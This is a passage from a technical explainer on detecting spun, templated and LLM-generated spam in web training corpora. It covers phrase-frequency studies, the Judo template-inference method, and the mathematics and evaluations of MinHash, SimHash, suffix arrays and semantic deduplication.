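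Ordinary pages also repeat each other often. On 44% of the pages from 2002 and 29% of those from 2004, at least half of the sampled phrases were popular. The most common phrases in the later crawl were sequences of numbers and letters from menus, followed by text such as copyright notices and forum software credits. The most common phrase from machine-generated spam ranked 36th. It came from pornographic pages built from a template whose blanks were filled with two to four words from a small dictionary.

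Fetterly and colleagues then looked for sites with a high average number of popular phrases and little variation between pages. They inspected the 15 largest in the 2002 crawl by hand. The German site came first. Two others were clearly spam: one recombined its own text about satellite television, and the other had copied more than half of each page from a public web directory. Three were pornographic sites. The remaining nine were a weather site, which described every place with the same few terms, and information sites that generated pages from a database. A pipeline that deleted all such sites would lose a lot of legitimate text.

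The researchers also tried to find where a page's phrases came from. They started with the page that shared the largest number of popular phrases with the suspect page, then repeatedly added whichever page covered the most of the remaining phrases until none were missing. For the German spam, nearly all of the matching pages were on other servers, which suggests that the operator had copied the sentences. But a catalogue of online courses produced a similar pattern, because other sites carried the same course descriptions. The method finds reuse but doesn't show whether it is abusive, and it took so much computation that the researchers ran it only on samples.

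### Recovering a template from its output

With enough messages from one template, software can work out the template itself. Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) showed this for email in *Botnet Judo*. Most email spam at the time came from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that received templates from the spammer and generated the messages themselves. The researchers ran some of this software in a controlled environment and collected what it tried to send. Their program, Judo, then worked in three steps:

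1. It finds the anchors, which are pieces of text at least six characters long that appear in every message in the same order.
2. It examines what varies between the anchors. If it has probably seen all the options for a slot, it lists them. Otherwise it treats the slot as random characters.
3. It combines the anchors and slots into a regular expression, a search pattern that should match anything else the template produces.

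The second step requires a decision about when to stop waiting for new options. Suppose the program has seen *m* messages, and the rarest option so far makes up a fraction *f* of them. If there were one more option, at least as common as that, the chance of not having seen it yet would be at most:

(1 − f / (1 + f))^m

Judo accepts the list when this falls to 1%. One slot in the comment template above has nine adjectives. If all nine have appeared equally often, *f* is 1/9 and the formula becomes 0.9^m, which drops below 1% at 44 messages. In a real sample some adjectives would be rarer than others, so it would take more messages.

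Pitsillidis and colleagues tested Judo on 10,676 templates from the Storm botnet. They generated up to 1,000 messages from each template to train Judo and another 4,000 to test the resulting pattern. Most templates advertised drugs or spread the botnet's own software, and included a link. The rest promoted cheap stocks in very short messages made up entirely of slots with many options. The table gives the average share of test messages that Judo missed.

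| Messages to learn from | Drug and self-spreading spam | Stock spam |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.16% | 62.13% |
| 50 | 0.06% | 57.25% |
| 100 | 0% | 45.04% |
| 500 | Under 0.01% | 18.21% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.21% |

Fifty messages were nearly always enough for the first group, while the stock spam needed close to a thousand. Comment spam probably falls in between, because it is as short as the stock messages, but recipes like the nine-slot one have fixed wording and short lists of options.

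Judo also did well on live spam from four other botnets. For each botnet, it learned from half a million messages in the order they were sent while checking another half million from the same stream. It missed at most 1.21% of the second half million, including messages that came before it had a pattern for their template. Its patterns matched almost none of the more than one million legitimate emails checked. The researchers expected that spammers could respond by shuffling the word order or giving each hijacked computer a template with its own peculiarities.

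In *Spam ain’t as Diverse as It Seems*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2014) applied the same idea to social networks, analysing the text of a large collection of spam to find its underlying templates.

A web crawl may well contain a thousand comments from one template, but they will be scattered across unrelated pages and mixed with other comments. Judo's task is easier because all its messages come from a known botnet, but it still relies on the first few messages from a new template arriving together. If messages from different templates are mixed, only the text they share can serve as an anchor, and the resulting pattern is too general.

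Someone cleaning a corpus would therefore have to separate the comments from their pages and group them by campaign before inferring any templates. Popular phrases of the kind Fetterly and colleagues counted could be a starting point. For example, a search for "and will be tweeting this to my followers" would collect the outputs of the nine-slot recipe even if the slot contents were unknown. Ordinary pipelines do not do this because they group only whole documents.

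### Comments and reviews written by language models

When a language model writes each message separately, there may be no fixed phrase to search for. SentinelOne's *AkiraBot* describes a program that advertised search-ranking services to small businesses. The program copied text from a target's website and sent it to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini with an outline of the message. The model returned a version that briefly described that business, so the advertisement looked as though somebody had read the site.

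SentinelOne, a security company, obtained the bot's logs, which listed more than 80,000 domains successfully spammed by January 2025 and more than 420,000 targeted overall. These figures are a poor guide to how much of the spam entered training data, because the bot mainly used contact forms and chat windows, whose messages do not normally appear on public pages. *OpenAI-Generated Spam* (The Hacker News, 2025) also lists comment sections among the targets. SentinelOne found one public comment from 2023 that matched a template in the bot's files, but did not count how many others there were.

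Because the wording now varied so much, SentinelOne considered the advertised web addresses the easiest thing to block, even though the spammers kept changing those too. It also noticed that five-star reviews of the services on Trustpilot made much the same points in different words. The reviewers tended to have written exactly one other review, one to five days earlier. SentinelOne suspected that the spammers had generated some of these reviews but could not be sure. The account histories were at least as suspicious as the text, but a corpus that keeps only the review text would not include them.

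Researchers who study ordinary comments also struggle to tell who wrote them. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) combined an AI detector with measures such as comment length and predictability of wording to estimate which Reddit comments were written with help from a language model. It acknowledged that none of these tools is fully accurate.

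The blog post *sneaky spam in conversational replies to blog posts* (2026) shows how natural comment spam can now look. Three comments, in a chain of replies, discussed a post about apps that tell people when their friends are nearby. The second compared the uncertainty of location sharing to checking promotions and linked to a promotions site. A language model could easily write such an exchange, but so could a person. In 2013, Hanselman's readers were already describing spam that responded to the content of a post.

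## Why MinHash misses spun and templated text: the mathematics

MinHash accurately estimates how many shingles two pages share. It misses spun text because replacing a few words changes a large fraction of the shingles, so the true overlap is low. Whether it catches templated text depends on how much of the page the template's slots fill and where they fall.

Andrei Broder developed MinHash in the 1990s for AltaVista, an early search engine. In *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents* (2000), he recalls a colleague's complaint that variants of one document often filled half of the first page of results. The variants differed in things like formatting, logos and minor corrections, and nobody had altered them to avoid detection.

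### Why two pages share a minimum hash

A hash function turns each shingle into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same shingle. A page's minimum hash is the smallest number among its shingles. To see how often two pages have the same minimum hash, pool their distinct shingles and look at the one with the smallest number:

1. If both pages contain that shingle, its number is the minimum for both, so the minimum hashes match.
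2. If only one page contains it, the other page has a larger minimum, so they differ.
3. Every shingle in the pool is equally likely to have the smallest number. The probability of a match is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the size of the pool, which is the Jaccard similarity *J*.

For the plumbing advertisements A and B, which differ only in the town, the probability is 4/8. For A and its spun version C, it is 2/10.

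A single match or mismatch gives only a rough estimate of *J*, so the software repeats this with many hash functions and stores the list of minimums as the page's signature. With *n* functions, the share of positions where two signatures agree estimates *J* with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/n). For *J* = 0.8 and 112 functions, the error is about 0.04, regardless of page length.

### From signatures to candidate pairs

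Comparing every pair of signatures would take too long. The textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* gives the example of a million documents, which form half a trillion pairs. At a microsecond per pair, a laptop would need almost six days, and web corpora have billions of documents.

Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of these comparisons. The software cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* hashes and puts pages with an identical band into the same bucket. Two pages become a candidate pair if they share a bucket for at least one band. The probability follows in four steps:

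- All *r* hashes in a given band agree with probability J^r.
- At least one of them differs with probability 1 − J^r.
- Every one of the *b* bands contains a difference with probability (1 − J^r)^b.
- At least one band agrees completely with probability 1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a common setting, with 14 bands of 8 hashes and five-word shingles. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports using 450 bands of 20 hashes, which takes 9,000 hash functions instead of 112 and gives a sharper cutoff.

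| Jaccard similarity | Chance with 14 bands of 8 | Chance with 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |

With the smaller setting, a pair with a similarity *J* of about 0.68 has an even chance of being detected. Below that the chance falls quickly, because halving *J* makes a match in any one band 2⁸ = 256 times less likely. The larger setting detects more pairs at 0.8 but far fewer at 0.6, so its sharper cutoff takes more computation and makes moderately altered copies harder to find.

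These figures also assume that the software compares the two pages at all. The FineWeb developers deduplicated each crawl separately. The *Olmo 3* pipeline split its 12.7 billion pages into 32 parts and ran MinHash within each part. If the split was random, two copies of an article had a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same part.

### A spun article

Suppose a spinner replaces each word with probability *p*, independently of the others. A shingle of *k* words survives only if all its words do, which has probability:

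s = (1 − p)^k

If the source and the copy have *N* distinct shingles each, they share about *sN* of them. The pool contains 2*N* − *sN*, so:

J = s / (2 − s)

For *p* = 0.25 and *k* = 5, *s* is 0.75⁵ = 0.237 and *J* is 0.13. With 14 bands of 8 hashes, the copy and its source become a candidate pair about 1.5 times in a million. One word in four is the minimum rate that The Best Spinner's manual recommended, but much lighter spinning is already enough to escape:

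| Share of words replaced | Jaccard similarity to the source | Chance of becoming a candidate pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.82 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.63 | 30% |
| 10% | 0.42 | 1.3% |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.00015% |

Two spun copies resemble each other even less than they resemble the source, because a word matches only if both copies keep it or both replace it with the same alternative. If each replaced word has three equally likely alternatives, the probability of a match is 0.75² + 0.25²/3 = 0.58. The similarity between the copies is then only 0.03, and the probability that they become a candidate pair is about three in 100 billion. This comparison is the more relevant one when the source article is not in the crawl.

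Real spinners leave some of the selected words unchanged and sometimes replace whole phrases, and both raise the similarity above what independent word replacement would give. Replacing phrases raises it because three adjacent changes break only seven five-word shingles, while three changes far apart break 15. Changing exactly every fourth word lowers it, because no five-word shingle stays intact, while random replacement at the same rate leaves 24% of them intact.

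The lightest settings that Zhang and colleagues tried gave an average similarity of 60.7% on four-word shingles, or about 51% if that average included self-matches. The first two effects probably explain why it was so high. A pair with a similarity between 51% and 60.7% would still have only a 6% to 23% chance of becoming a candidate.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito et al., 2021) includes a pair of texts from C4, an older web corpus, that look spun. One begins "Due to high demand, we have yet to critique this request" and the other "Due to a heavy overflow, we have not been able to critique this request". Later, "unwavering staff" becomes "unshakable staff" and "speed" becomes "efficiency". Turning one text into the other takes 11 word edits out of 56 words, so they are about 80% alike by edit distance. But they share only 31 of 72 distinct five-word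 shingles, a Jaccard similarity of 0.43. MinHash with 14 bands of 8 hashes would select them as a candidate pair 1.6% of the time.

Lee and colleagues did find this pair, even though their 450 bands of 20 hashes would give it only about a 2 in 100,000 chance of matching. A campaign with thousands of copies contains millions of pairs, so a few should match by luck. However, the paper's appendix also describes a check for a Jaccard similarity above 0.8, which this pair should have failed.

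### A templated page

Now take two pages with *F* words of fixed wording and *S* words in slots, and suppose that the slots contain entirely different text on each page. If the slots are few and long, nearly all the shingles from the fixed wording match. The pool contains these once and each page's slot text separately:

J ≈ F / (F + 2S)

If each page has 300 fixed and 100 varying words, *J* is 300/500 = 0.6, and the pair has a 21% chance of becoming a candidate. *J* reaches 0.8 only if *S* is at most *F*/8, so the slots can fill at most a ninth of the page.

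The formula is too generous when the slots are short and scattered, because each slot also breaks the shingles that overlap its edges. With *m* slots it becomes:

J ≈ (F − m(k − 1)) / (F + 2S + m(k − 1))

If the same 100 varying words are spread across ten slots of ten words each, *J* falls from 0.6 to 0.48. With twenty slots of five words, *J* falls to 0.38, and the chance that the two documents become a candidate pair is below 1%.

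This effect is large in another pair of C4 texts from Lee and colleagues' paper. Both advertise a price comparison for a medical procedure and differ only in the hospital, the procedure and the place, which take up 13 of 67 words in one text and 11 of 65 in the other. Without the edge effects, their similarity would be 0.69. It is actually 0.35 (32 shared shingles out of 92), because the names recur throughout and leave few long stretches of fixed text. A reader would recognize the template immediately, but the 14-band setting would match the pair only about 0.3% of the time.

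### Shorter shingles and lower thresholds

A developer can catch more of these pages by using shorter shingles, because each replaced word then breaks fewer shingles. The table shows the effect on the article with one word in four replaced. The values for character shingles are based on the assumption that every word has five letters and that synonyms share no letters.

| Type of shingle | Jaccard similarity | Chance with 14 bands of 8 |
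|---|---|---|
| 13 words | 0.01 | Practically zero |
| 5 words | 0.13 | 0.00015% |
| 3 words | 0.27 | 0.04% |
| 9 characters | 0.37 | 0.5% |
| 5 characters | 0.49 | 4% |
| Single words | 0.6 | 21% |

Character shingles do better than one might expect because a run of five characters spans only one or two words. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) used them with the same 14 bands of 8 hashes to deduplicate Arabic, Turkish and Hindi web text. MinHash with these settings would still miss 96% of the pairs in this example.

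Shorter shingles also make unrelated pages look more alike. *Finding Similar Items* advises choosing *k* large enough that any given shingle is unlikely to appear in any given document. Its rule of thumb is to treat English as if it had 20 equally common characters, which gives 3.2 million possible five-character shingles. That is enough for emails, but nine characters are safer for long documents. Single words are a much worse choice because almost every English page contains "the", "and" and "of". They also discard word order, so a page would match any rearrangement of its own words.

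Longer shingles have the opposite problem. *Zyda* (2024), a report on a 1.3-trillion-token dataset, used 13-word shingles and tried similarity thresholds of 40% and 80%. Most duplicates found at 80% looked very similar, while the 40% threshold also found duplicates across different formats. Even the 40% threshold would miss the spun article, which has a similarity of about 1% on 13-word shingles.

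Lowering the threshold means using fewer hashes per band. If a developer rearranges the 112 hashes into 56 bands of 2, the spun copy and its source become a candidate pair 64% of the time, up from 1.5 in a million. But a pair with a similarity of 0.01 also has a 0.56% chance of becoming a candidate. If all the pairs among a million unrelated pages were that similar, the software would have to check about 2.8 billion of them. With 14 bands of 8, the expected number is close to zero.

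The check on candidate pairs also needs a lower threshold, or it will reject the extra matches. Alrashed and Orabona, for instance, accept a pair only if its estimated similarity is at least 0.8. But many harmless pairs are as similar as a match at 0.13. Two independent 500-word news articles that quote the same 120-word statement share 116 of 876 distinct five-word shingles, for a similarity of 0.13. A threshold low enough to remove the spun copy would also remove one of the news articles.

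### Chaining

Pipelines usually merge matched pairs into clusters, as DSpin does, and keep one page from each. Two pages can share a cluster without matching directly, so clustering can make up for many missed pairs.

When a dataset contains many pages from the template with 300 fixed and 100 varying words, a page lands in a shared bucket in any one band if all eight of its minimum hashes come from the fixed wording. The probability of this is 0.75⁸ = 0.10 per band, or 77% for at least one of the 14 bands. About three quarters of the pages should therefore end up in one cluster, although any two of them have only a 21% chance of matching directly.

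This works only if the pipeline accepts every candidate pair, as the FineWeb developers did. These pairs have a similarity of only 0.6, so Alrashed and Orabona's check would reject practically all of them and no cluster would form. The Olmo 3 pipeline also verifies the exact Jaccard similarity of its candidates. Such a check prevents false matches, but it also removes the links that would have revealed the template.

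Chaining can also help with light spinning. If a spinner replaces 5% of words, two copies have a similarity of about 0.43 and a 1.6% chance of becoming a candidate pair. In a campaign of 1,000 copies, each would match 16 others on average, so most would probably join a single cluster. If the spinner replaces 25% of words, matches between copies are so rare that chaining makes no practical difference.

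But a chain can also connect pages that have little in common. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* compares this to successive versions of a paper, in which each is roughly the same as the one before but version 100 is probably quite far from version 1. Jaccard distance, 1 − *J*, obeys the triangle inequality, so if two links each have similarity 0.8, the pages at the ends must have similarity of at least 0.6. With three links the minimum falls to 0.4, and with five it is 0. The largest cluster that Lee and colleagues found in C4 had 250,933 pages. Keeping only one of those pages is sensible if they all came from a single template, but could discard a lot of distinct text if a long chain connected them.

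### SimHash, suffix arrays and Bloom filters

SimHash, which Moses Charikar developed, compares words instead of shingles. The software assigns each word a random list of +1s and −1s, adds up the lists for all the words on a page, and records only whether each total is positive. The result is a string of bits. The more similar two pages' word counts are, the more bits agree. If θ is the angle between the two vectors of word counts, the expected share of agreeing bits is about:

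1 − θ / 180°

The spun and templated examples get the same score with this method. Each pair has three quarters of its words in common, so if no word repeats, the cosine of the angle is 0.75 and the angle is 41°. About 77% of bits should agree, or 296 out of 384. A search-engine test described below required 372. Common words such as "the" repeat often and rarely change, which would raise the score on real pages. Even so, 372 bits corresponds to a cosine of 0.995, or roughly one changed word in 200.

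A suffix array finds repeated passages inside documents. The software joins the whole corpus into one long text and sorts all its suffixes, the strings that start at each position and run to the end. In "banana", the suffixes "ana" and "anana" are adjacent after sorting because they start the same way. Suffixes that begin with the same passage are therefore grouped together in the sorted list, and a single pass finds all the repeats. Lee and colleagues removed repeats of at least 50 tokens, about 40 words of ordinary English.

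At the 25% spinning rate, a run of 40 words stays unchanged with probability 0.75⁴⁰, or one in 100,000. Even a 500-word article has about one chance in a thousand of containing such a run. For templated text, the layout matters more than the share of fixed words. The method removes the 300 fixed words if they form a few long blocks, leaving the slot text behind. If twenty slots divide them evenly, each block has about 14 words, which is too short for the method to remove.

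A Bloom filter is a compact record of the items a program has already processed. It starts as a row of zeros. For each item, several hash functions pick positions in the row, and the program sets them to one. If all of an item's positions are already ones, the program has probably processed that item before. The filter can wrongly flag a new item as a repeat, but it always flags a real repeat.

How well a hash filter removes spam depends on which text is hashed. Lee and colleagues report that the developers of RealNews, a corpus of news articles, stored a hash of each document's first 100 characters. That is about 17 words, and at the 25% spinning rate, all of them stay unchanged less than 1% of the time. For templated pages, the result depends on whether a slot falls within those 100 characters. If none does, the filter removes every copy after the first, however much the rest of the page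 varies.

A developer can also put individual shingles into the filter and drop a page when most of its shingles are already there. This compares each page with all earlier pages, not just one. Suppose again that the spinner replaces a quarter of the words and has three alternatives for each. When the filter contains only the source's shingles, it already holds 24% of a new copy's five-word shingles. After 100 other copies are added, it holds about 68%, and after 1,000, about 91%, because the spinner keeps producing the same combinations. A rule that dropped pages at 80% would miss the early copies and catch most of the later ones.

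The drawback is again false matches, because many legitimate pages also share much of their wording with other pages, as Fetterly and colleagues found when they counted popular phrases.

### A comparison on a real crawl

*Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages* (Henzinger, 2006) compared Broder's shingling method with SimHash on 1.6 billion pages crawled by Google, after exact duplicates had been removed. Shingling used eight-word shingles and 84 minimum hashes in six groups of 14, and matched two pages if at least two groups were identical. SimHash used 384 bits, so both methods stored 48 bytes per page. A person then judged a random sample of about 1,900 matched pairs from each method.

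| | Shingling | SimHash |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 1.8 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Share of pairs on the same site | 92% | 74% |
| Share judged correct, all pairs | 38% | 50% |
| Share judged correct, same site | 34% | 36% |
| Share judged correct, different sites | 86% | 90% |

Most of the errors came from templates. Henzinger counted a pair as wrong if the main item differed, as when two shopping pages had the same standard text but sold different products. This rule is reasonable for a search engine, whose users may want either product. Someone removing templated spam from a training corpus might want to catch many of the pairs she counted as errors.

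The two methods also failed on different templates. Two databases, one of genetic sequences and one of local history, supplied 28% of the pairs that shingling matched. Their pages differed in a single block of 10 to 30 words, which left long stretches of text identical. SimHash matched almost none of these pairs, because that many different words change too many bits. SimHash's largest source of errors was a British business directory whose pages shared about 1,000 words and differed in one to five scattered ones. Shingling matched none of the sampled pairs from that site, because each scattered word changes up to eight shingles.

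Henzinger therefore tried keeping only the shingling matches on which at least 355 SimHash bits also agreed. This raised the share of correct pairs to 79% and kept 79% of the correct pairs that shingling had found. The filter cannot recover copies that shingling missed.

The high accuracy across different sites is little evidence of how well either method detects spun text. Of the 152 cross-site pairs in the shingling sample, 108 differed only in a web address, typically on pages that advertised a domain name for sale. Henzinger could not measure what share of all near-duplicates either method found, because nobody could identify them all by hand in 1.6 billion pages. By Broder's formula, her shingling settings give a pair with a similarity of 0.91 an even chance of matching, and the templated example, at 0.6, less than a 1 in 100,000 chance.

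## Semantic deduplication, and tests of detectors on known copies

Semantic deduplication compares documents by their embeddings instead of their shingles. Replacing a word with a synonym should barely change the embedding, so the method ought to catch spun text that MinHash misses. To test this, researchers need a collection in which they know every copy. Henzinger had no such collection, so she could measure wrong matches but not missed ones. Later studies labelled old newspaper articles by hand or created their own altered copies of texts.

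### How semantic deduplication works

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, described a procedure that several later tools copy. For text it works like this:

1. A neural network turns each document into an embedding. Abbas and colleagues used OPT, a language model, in a small version with 125 million parameters, and took the vector it computed for the document's last token.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into clusters, each around a central point. For text from C4 they used 11,000 clusters.
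3. Within each cluster, software computes the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors, cos θ = u · v / (|u| |v|). Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1.
4. Pairs that score at least 1 − ε count as duplicates. The software keeps one document from each group of duplicates, the one least similar to the cluster's centre, and deletes the rest.

Clustering *n* documents into *k* equal groups cuts the number of comparisons from the order of *n*² to *n*²/*k*. The software never compares copies that land in different clusters, but this may not matter much. When Abbas and colleagues tried between 10,000 and 70,000 clusters on a collection of images, the accuracy of models trained on the deduplicated data varied by about half a percentage point.

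The threshold matters more, and Abbas and colleagues chose it according to how much data they wanted to keep, not what counts as a duplicate. They tried two values of ε on a tenth of the clusters, then interpolated to find the value that would leave that amount.

The three plumbing advertisements show why the choice is hard. An embedding model would probably put all three close together, which is right for A and its spun version C. Whether A and B, which name different towns, count as duplicates depends on what the developer wants. A rival plumber in Leeds could also have written an advertisement that is as close to A as C is.

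### What the method removed from web text

C4's developers had already deleted repeated three-sentence passages, so few exact copies remained when SemDeDup was applied. At strict thresholds, SemDeDup removed templated text that differed only in a few words, such as a place or a name. At looser thresholds, it also removed advertisements for Nike shoes that did not necessarily share a template or any exact wording.

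Abbas and colleagues tested whether the deleted text mattered by training small models and measuring their perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better). A model trained on the 80% of C4 that SemDeDup kept matched one trained on the version that Lee and colleagues had deduplicated with MinHash, which kept 96.1%. Training on the reduced data for more than one pass could also match the full-data result with 10–15% less computation. When SemDeDup removed about 4% of the text, as MinHash had, the two methods gave similar results. The experiment shows that much of C4 is expendable, but not that embeddings pick out more harmful duplicates than MinHash does.

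The savings were larger for images. Abbas and colleagues removed half of a collection of 440 million images with little loss of accuracy. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes an independent re-implementation that cut a related collection from 377 million images to 199 million, also with negligible loss.

Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) started from web text that had already been deduplicated with MinHash. When they embedded a large sample, they found dense clusters of near-identical pages, including Nike advertisements generated from a single template. Their method, D4, first runs SemDeDup and keeps 75% of the documents. It then clusters those again and drops the documents closest to the cluster centres, which are the most typical. In their best configuration, D4 kept a quarter of the original documents.

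A model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on this selection needed 20% fewer training steps to reach the same perplexity as one trained on randomly chosen pages. It also scored 2% higher on average across 16 language tasks. Embedding the documents took 888 GPU hours, and the shorter training saved about 4,300. The relative saving grew with model size. Removing duplicates accounts for only part of this gain, because after SemDeDup, D4 discarded another two thirds of the documents for being typical.

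The models trained on D4's selection were also worse at predicting held-out web pages. Tirumala and colleagues found that most of the decline came from pages that closely resembled the training data and were already easy to predict. The models may just have been trained on less boilerplate. In the same experiments, models that predicted web pages better tended to do slightly worse on the language tasks, which supports that explanation.

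In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) filtered Common Crawl down to 23.29 billion English pages. MinHash reduced these to 7.97 billion, and embedding-based semantic deduplication then removed 19.4% of those, leaving 6.42 billion. Some of the redundant pages were repeat crawls that had changed just enough that MinHash missed them. Others came from templates, such as tax calculators for different jurisdictions, salary calculators for each state, and reference pages for colour codes. The largest clusters contained hundreds of thousands of pages, and 99.96% of the pages in the most repetitive cluster were duplicates.

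Li and colleagues do not say how many of the removed pages were spam, and their examples are mostly utility pages. They report that models did worse without semantic deduplication and attribute this to templated redundancy. But the caption of the relevant figure describes the comparison as one between exact and semantic deduplication, so MinHash may account for some of the difference.

*ManufactuBERT* (2025) reports an even larger reduction. It selected pages about manufacturing from FineWeb, and MinHash and SemDeDup together removed about 80% of them. Many of the removed pages were probably copies of the same page from different crawls, which FineWeb's pipeline does not compare.

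### Hand-labelled newspaper articles

The best evidence on how many copies each method misses comes from old newspapers. Local papers in the United States used to get more than half of their content from wire services and syndicates, and they cut the stories to fit. News dates quickly, so papers ran their copies of a story at about the same time, and annotators could find practically all of them by going through a few days of front pages.

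In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) used this to build NEWS-COPY, a dataset of 27,210 articles from 973 newspapers between 1920 and 1977, with 122,876 duplicate pairs. Two articles counted as duplicates if they came from the same source article, however heavily an editor had cut them. Separate reports of the same event did not count, even if they contained the same quotation. Two annotators who labelled the same pairs agreed on 98.1% of them.

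The duplicate pairs in the test set share an average of 23% of their five-word shingles, and 19% of the pairs have no run of ten words in common. A spinner would have to replace about 18% of the words at random to reduce the overlap to 23%. With 14 bands of 8 hashes, a pair with a similarity of exactly 0.23 has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of becoming a candidate.

Silcock and colleagues compared four methods:

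- **Hashing.** This was MinHash with ten hash functions.
- **Shingle overlap.** Software computed the exact Jaccard similarity of every pair from three-word shingles.
- **An embedding model.** They took a model that others had trained to recognize similar sentences and trained it further on labelled pairs of news articles. Articles whose embeddings were close enough went into the same cluster.
- **An embedding model with a second check.** A second, slower model processed the two articles of each promising pair together and decided whether they matched.

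They scored the resulting clusters against the human ones. The simplest score is the Rand index, the share of all pairs that both clusterings treat the same way, either together or apart. But only 54,996 of the 101 million pairs in the test set are duplicates, so a program that found nothing would score 99.95%. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by subtracting the agreement *E* that one would expect by chance:

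ARI = (RI − E) / (1 − E)

Chance now scores about 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. Silcock and colleagues multiply the result by 100.

| Method | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Embedding model without the extra training | 70 |
| Hashing | 73.7 |
| Exact shingle overlap | 75.0 |
| Embedding model trained on news pairs | 91.5 |
| The same, with a second model re-checking pairs | 93.7 |

Exact overlap scored hardly better than hashing, so most of the errors come from relying on shingles, not from MinHash's estimates. The researchers also tuned the shingle methods' thresholds on similar articles, which favoured those methods. A pipeline that accepts only pairs scoring above 0.8 would have missed many more copies.

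The untrained embedding model did slightly worse than hashing, so embeddings are not automatically the better choice. The improvement came from training the model on which differences to ignore and which to treat as real.

The noise in NEWS-COPY comes from editors who shortened articles and scanning software that misread letters, not from anyone trying to hide a copy. Spun text could be harder to match, because a spinner can change every sentence, while cutting a story leaves the remaining sentences mostly intact. It could also be easier, because synonyms, unlike scanning errors, are real words that an embedding model has been trained on. The score of 91.5 is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would do on spun text.

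Silcock and colleagues also ran their trained embedding model on 10 million newspaper articles. This took 11 hours and 45 minutes on one GPU, while hashing took 3 hours and 40 minutes, mostly on a CPU. The model found 810,080 reproduced articles with an average of 6.4 copies each, close to the 6.3 in the labelled data. Hashing found 486,460 with an average of 11.6 copies each, which suggests it merged unrelated stories.

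A web corpus is roughly a thousand times larger. For the 9.8 billion pages left after MinHash in the *Olmo 3* pipeline, computing embeddings at the same speed would take about 8,500 GPU hours, or one GPU for a year. Comparing all pairs would take about 3 million hours, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of pages. Dividing the pages into 11,000 equal clusters would reduce the comparison time to about 270 hours. A large developer could do this, but it is too slow to repeat casually. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a pipeline with no embedding stage, whose developers wanted to be able to rerun it whenever they added data.

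### Copies that hashing had missed in C4

Silcock and colleagues then applied their model to about 13 million news articles and 90,671 patents from C4. Their earlier hashing settings produced 40 times as many duplicate pairs as the embedding model, many of them wrong, so they switched to ten-word shingles and a threshold of 0.8.

| | News, embeddings | News, hashing | Patents, embeddings | Patents, hashing |
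|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles or patents in duplicate clusters | 902,019 | 81,994 | 7,431 | 733 |
| Duplicates that only this method found | 558,710 | 20,308 | 5,078 | 355 |
| Wrong clusters among those only this method found | 20% | 44% | 4% | 16% |

The last row comes from samples that the researchers checked by hand, with 50 clusters in each embedding sample. If the 20% error rate also holds for individual articles, the model found about 450,000 genuine copies that hashing had missed, or 3.4% of the news articles. Many of these copies came from news aggregators that lightly edit other sites' stories, a practice at least related to spinning. Machine translation was one source of variation among the patents.

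The very strict hashing settings partly explain the gap. With ten-word shingles, randomly replacing just over 1% of the words lowers a copy's similarity to the original below 0.8.

The counts also leave out some of the most repetitive text, because Silcock and colleagues ignored clusters with more than 1,000 news articles or 300 patents. The embedding model had found 34 such clusters, and hashing had found none. These clusters tended to be templates for things like medical reports, crime reports and obituaries.

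### Copies that researchers altered on purpose

Zhang, Vallis and colleagues (2023), in *RETSim*, altered Wikipedia texts in 41 languages. They inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced up to 25% of the words and characters, and up to 25% of the sentences and paragraphs. They then tested whether each detector could find the original in the collection. MinHash ranked the original first 54% of the time, and four general-purpose embedding models did so 82% to 94% of the time. RETSim, a small model trained on such alterations, reached 98%.

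The general embedding models handled changes to words and sentences well but were noticeably weaker on typing errors. On English texts, their results began to fall once more than about 20% of the text had changed, while RETSim's did not fall until around 40%.

The test put MinHash at somewhat of a disadvantage because, with ten hash functions, it can give a pair only 11 different scores, so it often cannot tell which of several similar texts is the closest. The test was also easy for every method in one respect. Each altered text had an original to find, so no method had to decide that a page has no copy. Zhang, Vallis and colleagues also report that RETSim set a new record at clustering spam, which is closer to the problem that corpus developers face.

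*Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* gives the most detailed figures for the output of real spinning tools. The table shows its results for Wikipedia text. The columns for Turnitin and PlagScan, two commercial plagiarism checkers, show how much of a document each matched to existing text. The last column shows how often Longformer, a neural language model, correctly judged whether a paragraph was spun.

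| Text | Turnitin | PlagScan | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 65.0% | – |
| SpinnerChief, 12.58% of words replaced on average | 74.5% | 19.1% | 63.0% |
| SpinnerChief, 19.37% replaced | 50.1% | 3.1% | 67.1% |
| SpinBot | 30.2% | 0.5% | 99.9% |

Longformer was nearly perfect on SpinBot because its training examples came from SpinBot. On SpinnerChief, which was not in its training data, it scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Volunteers who knew that some of the passages were spun averaged 78.4% on SpinBot and 65.6% on SpinnerChief. A detector trained on one tool's output can therefore do far better than people on that tool and about as well as people on another. A developer who trained an embedding model on spun pairs, as Silcock and colleagues did with news, would need examples from several tools to check whether it had the same weakness.

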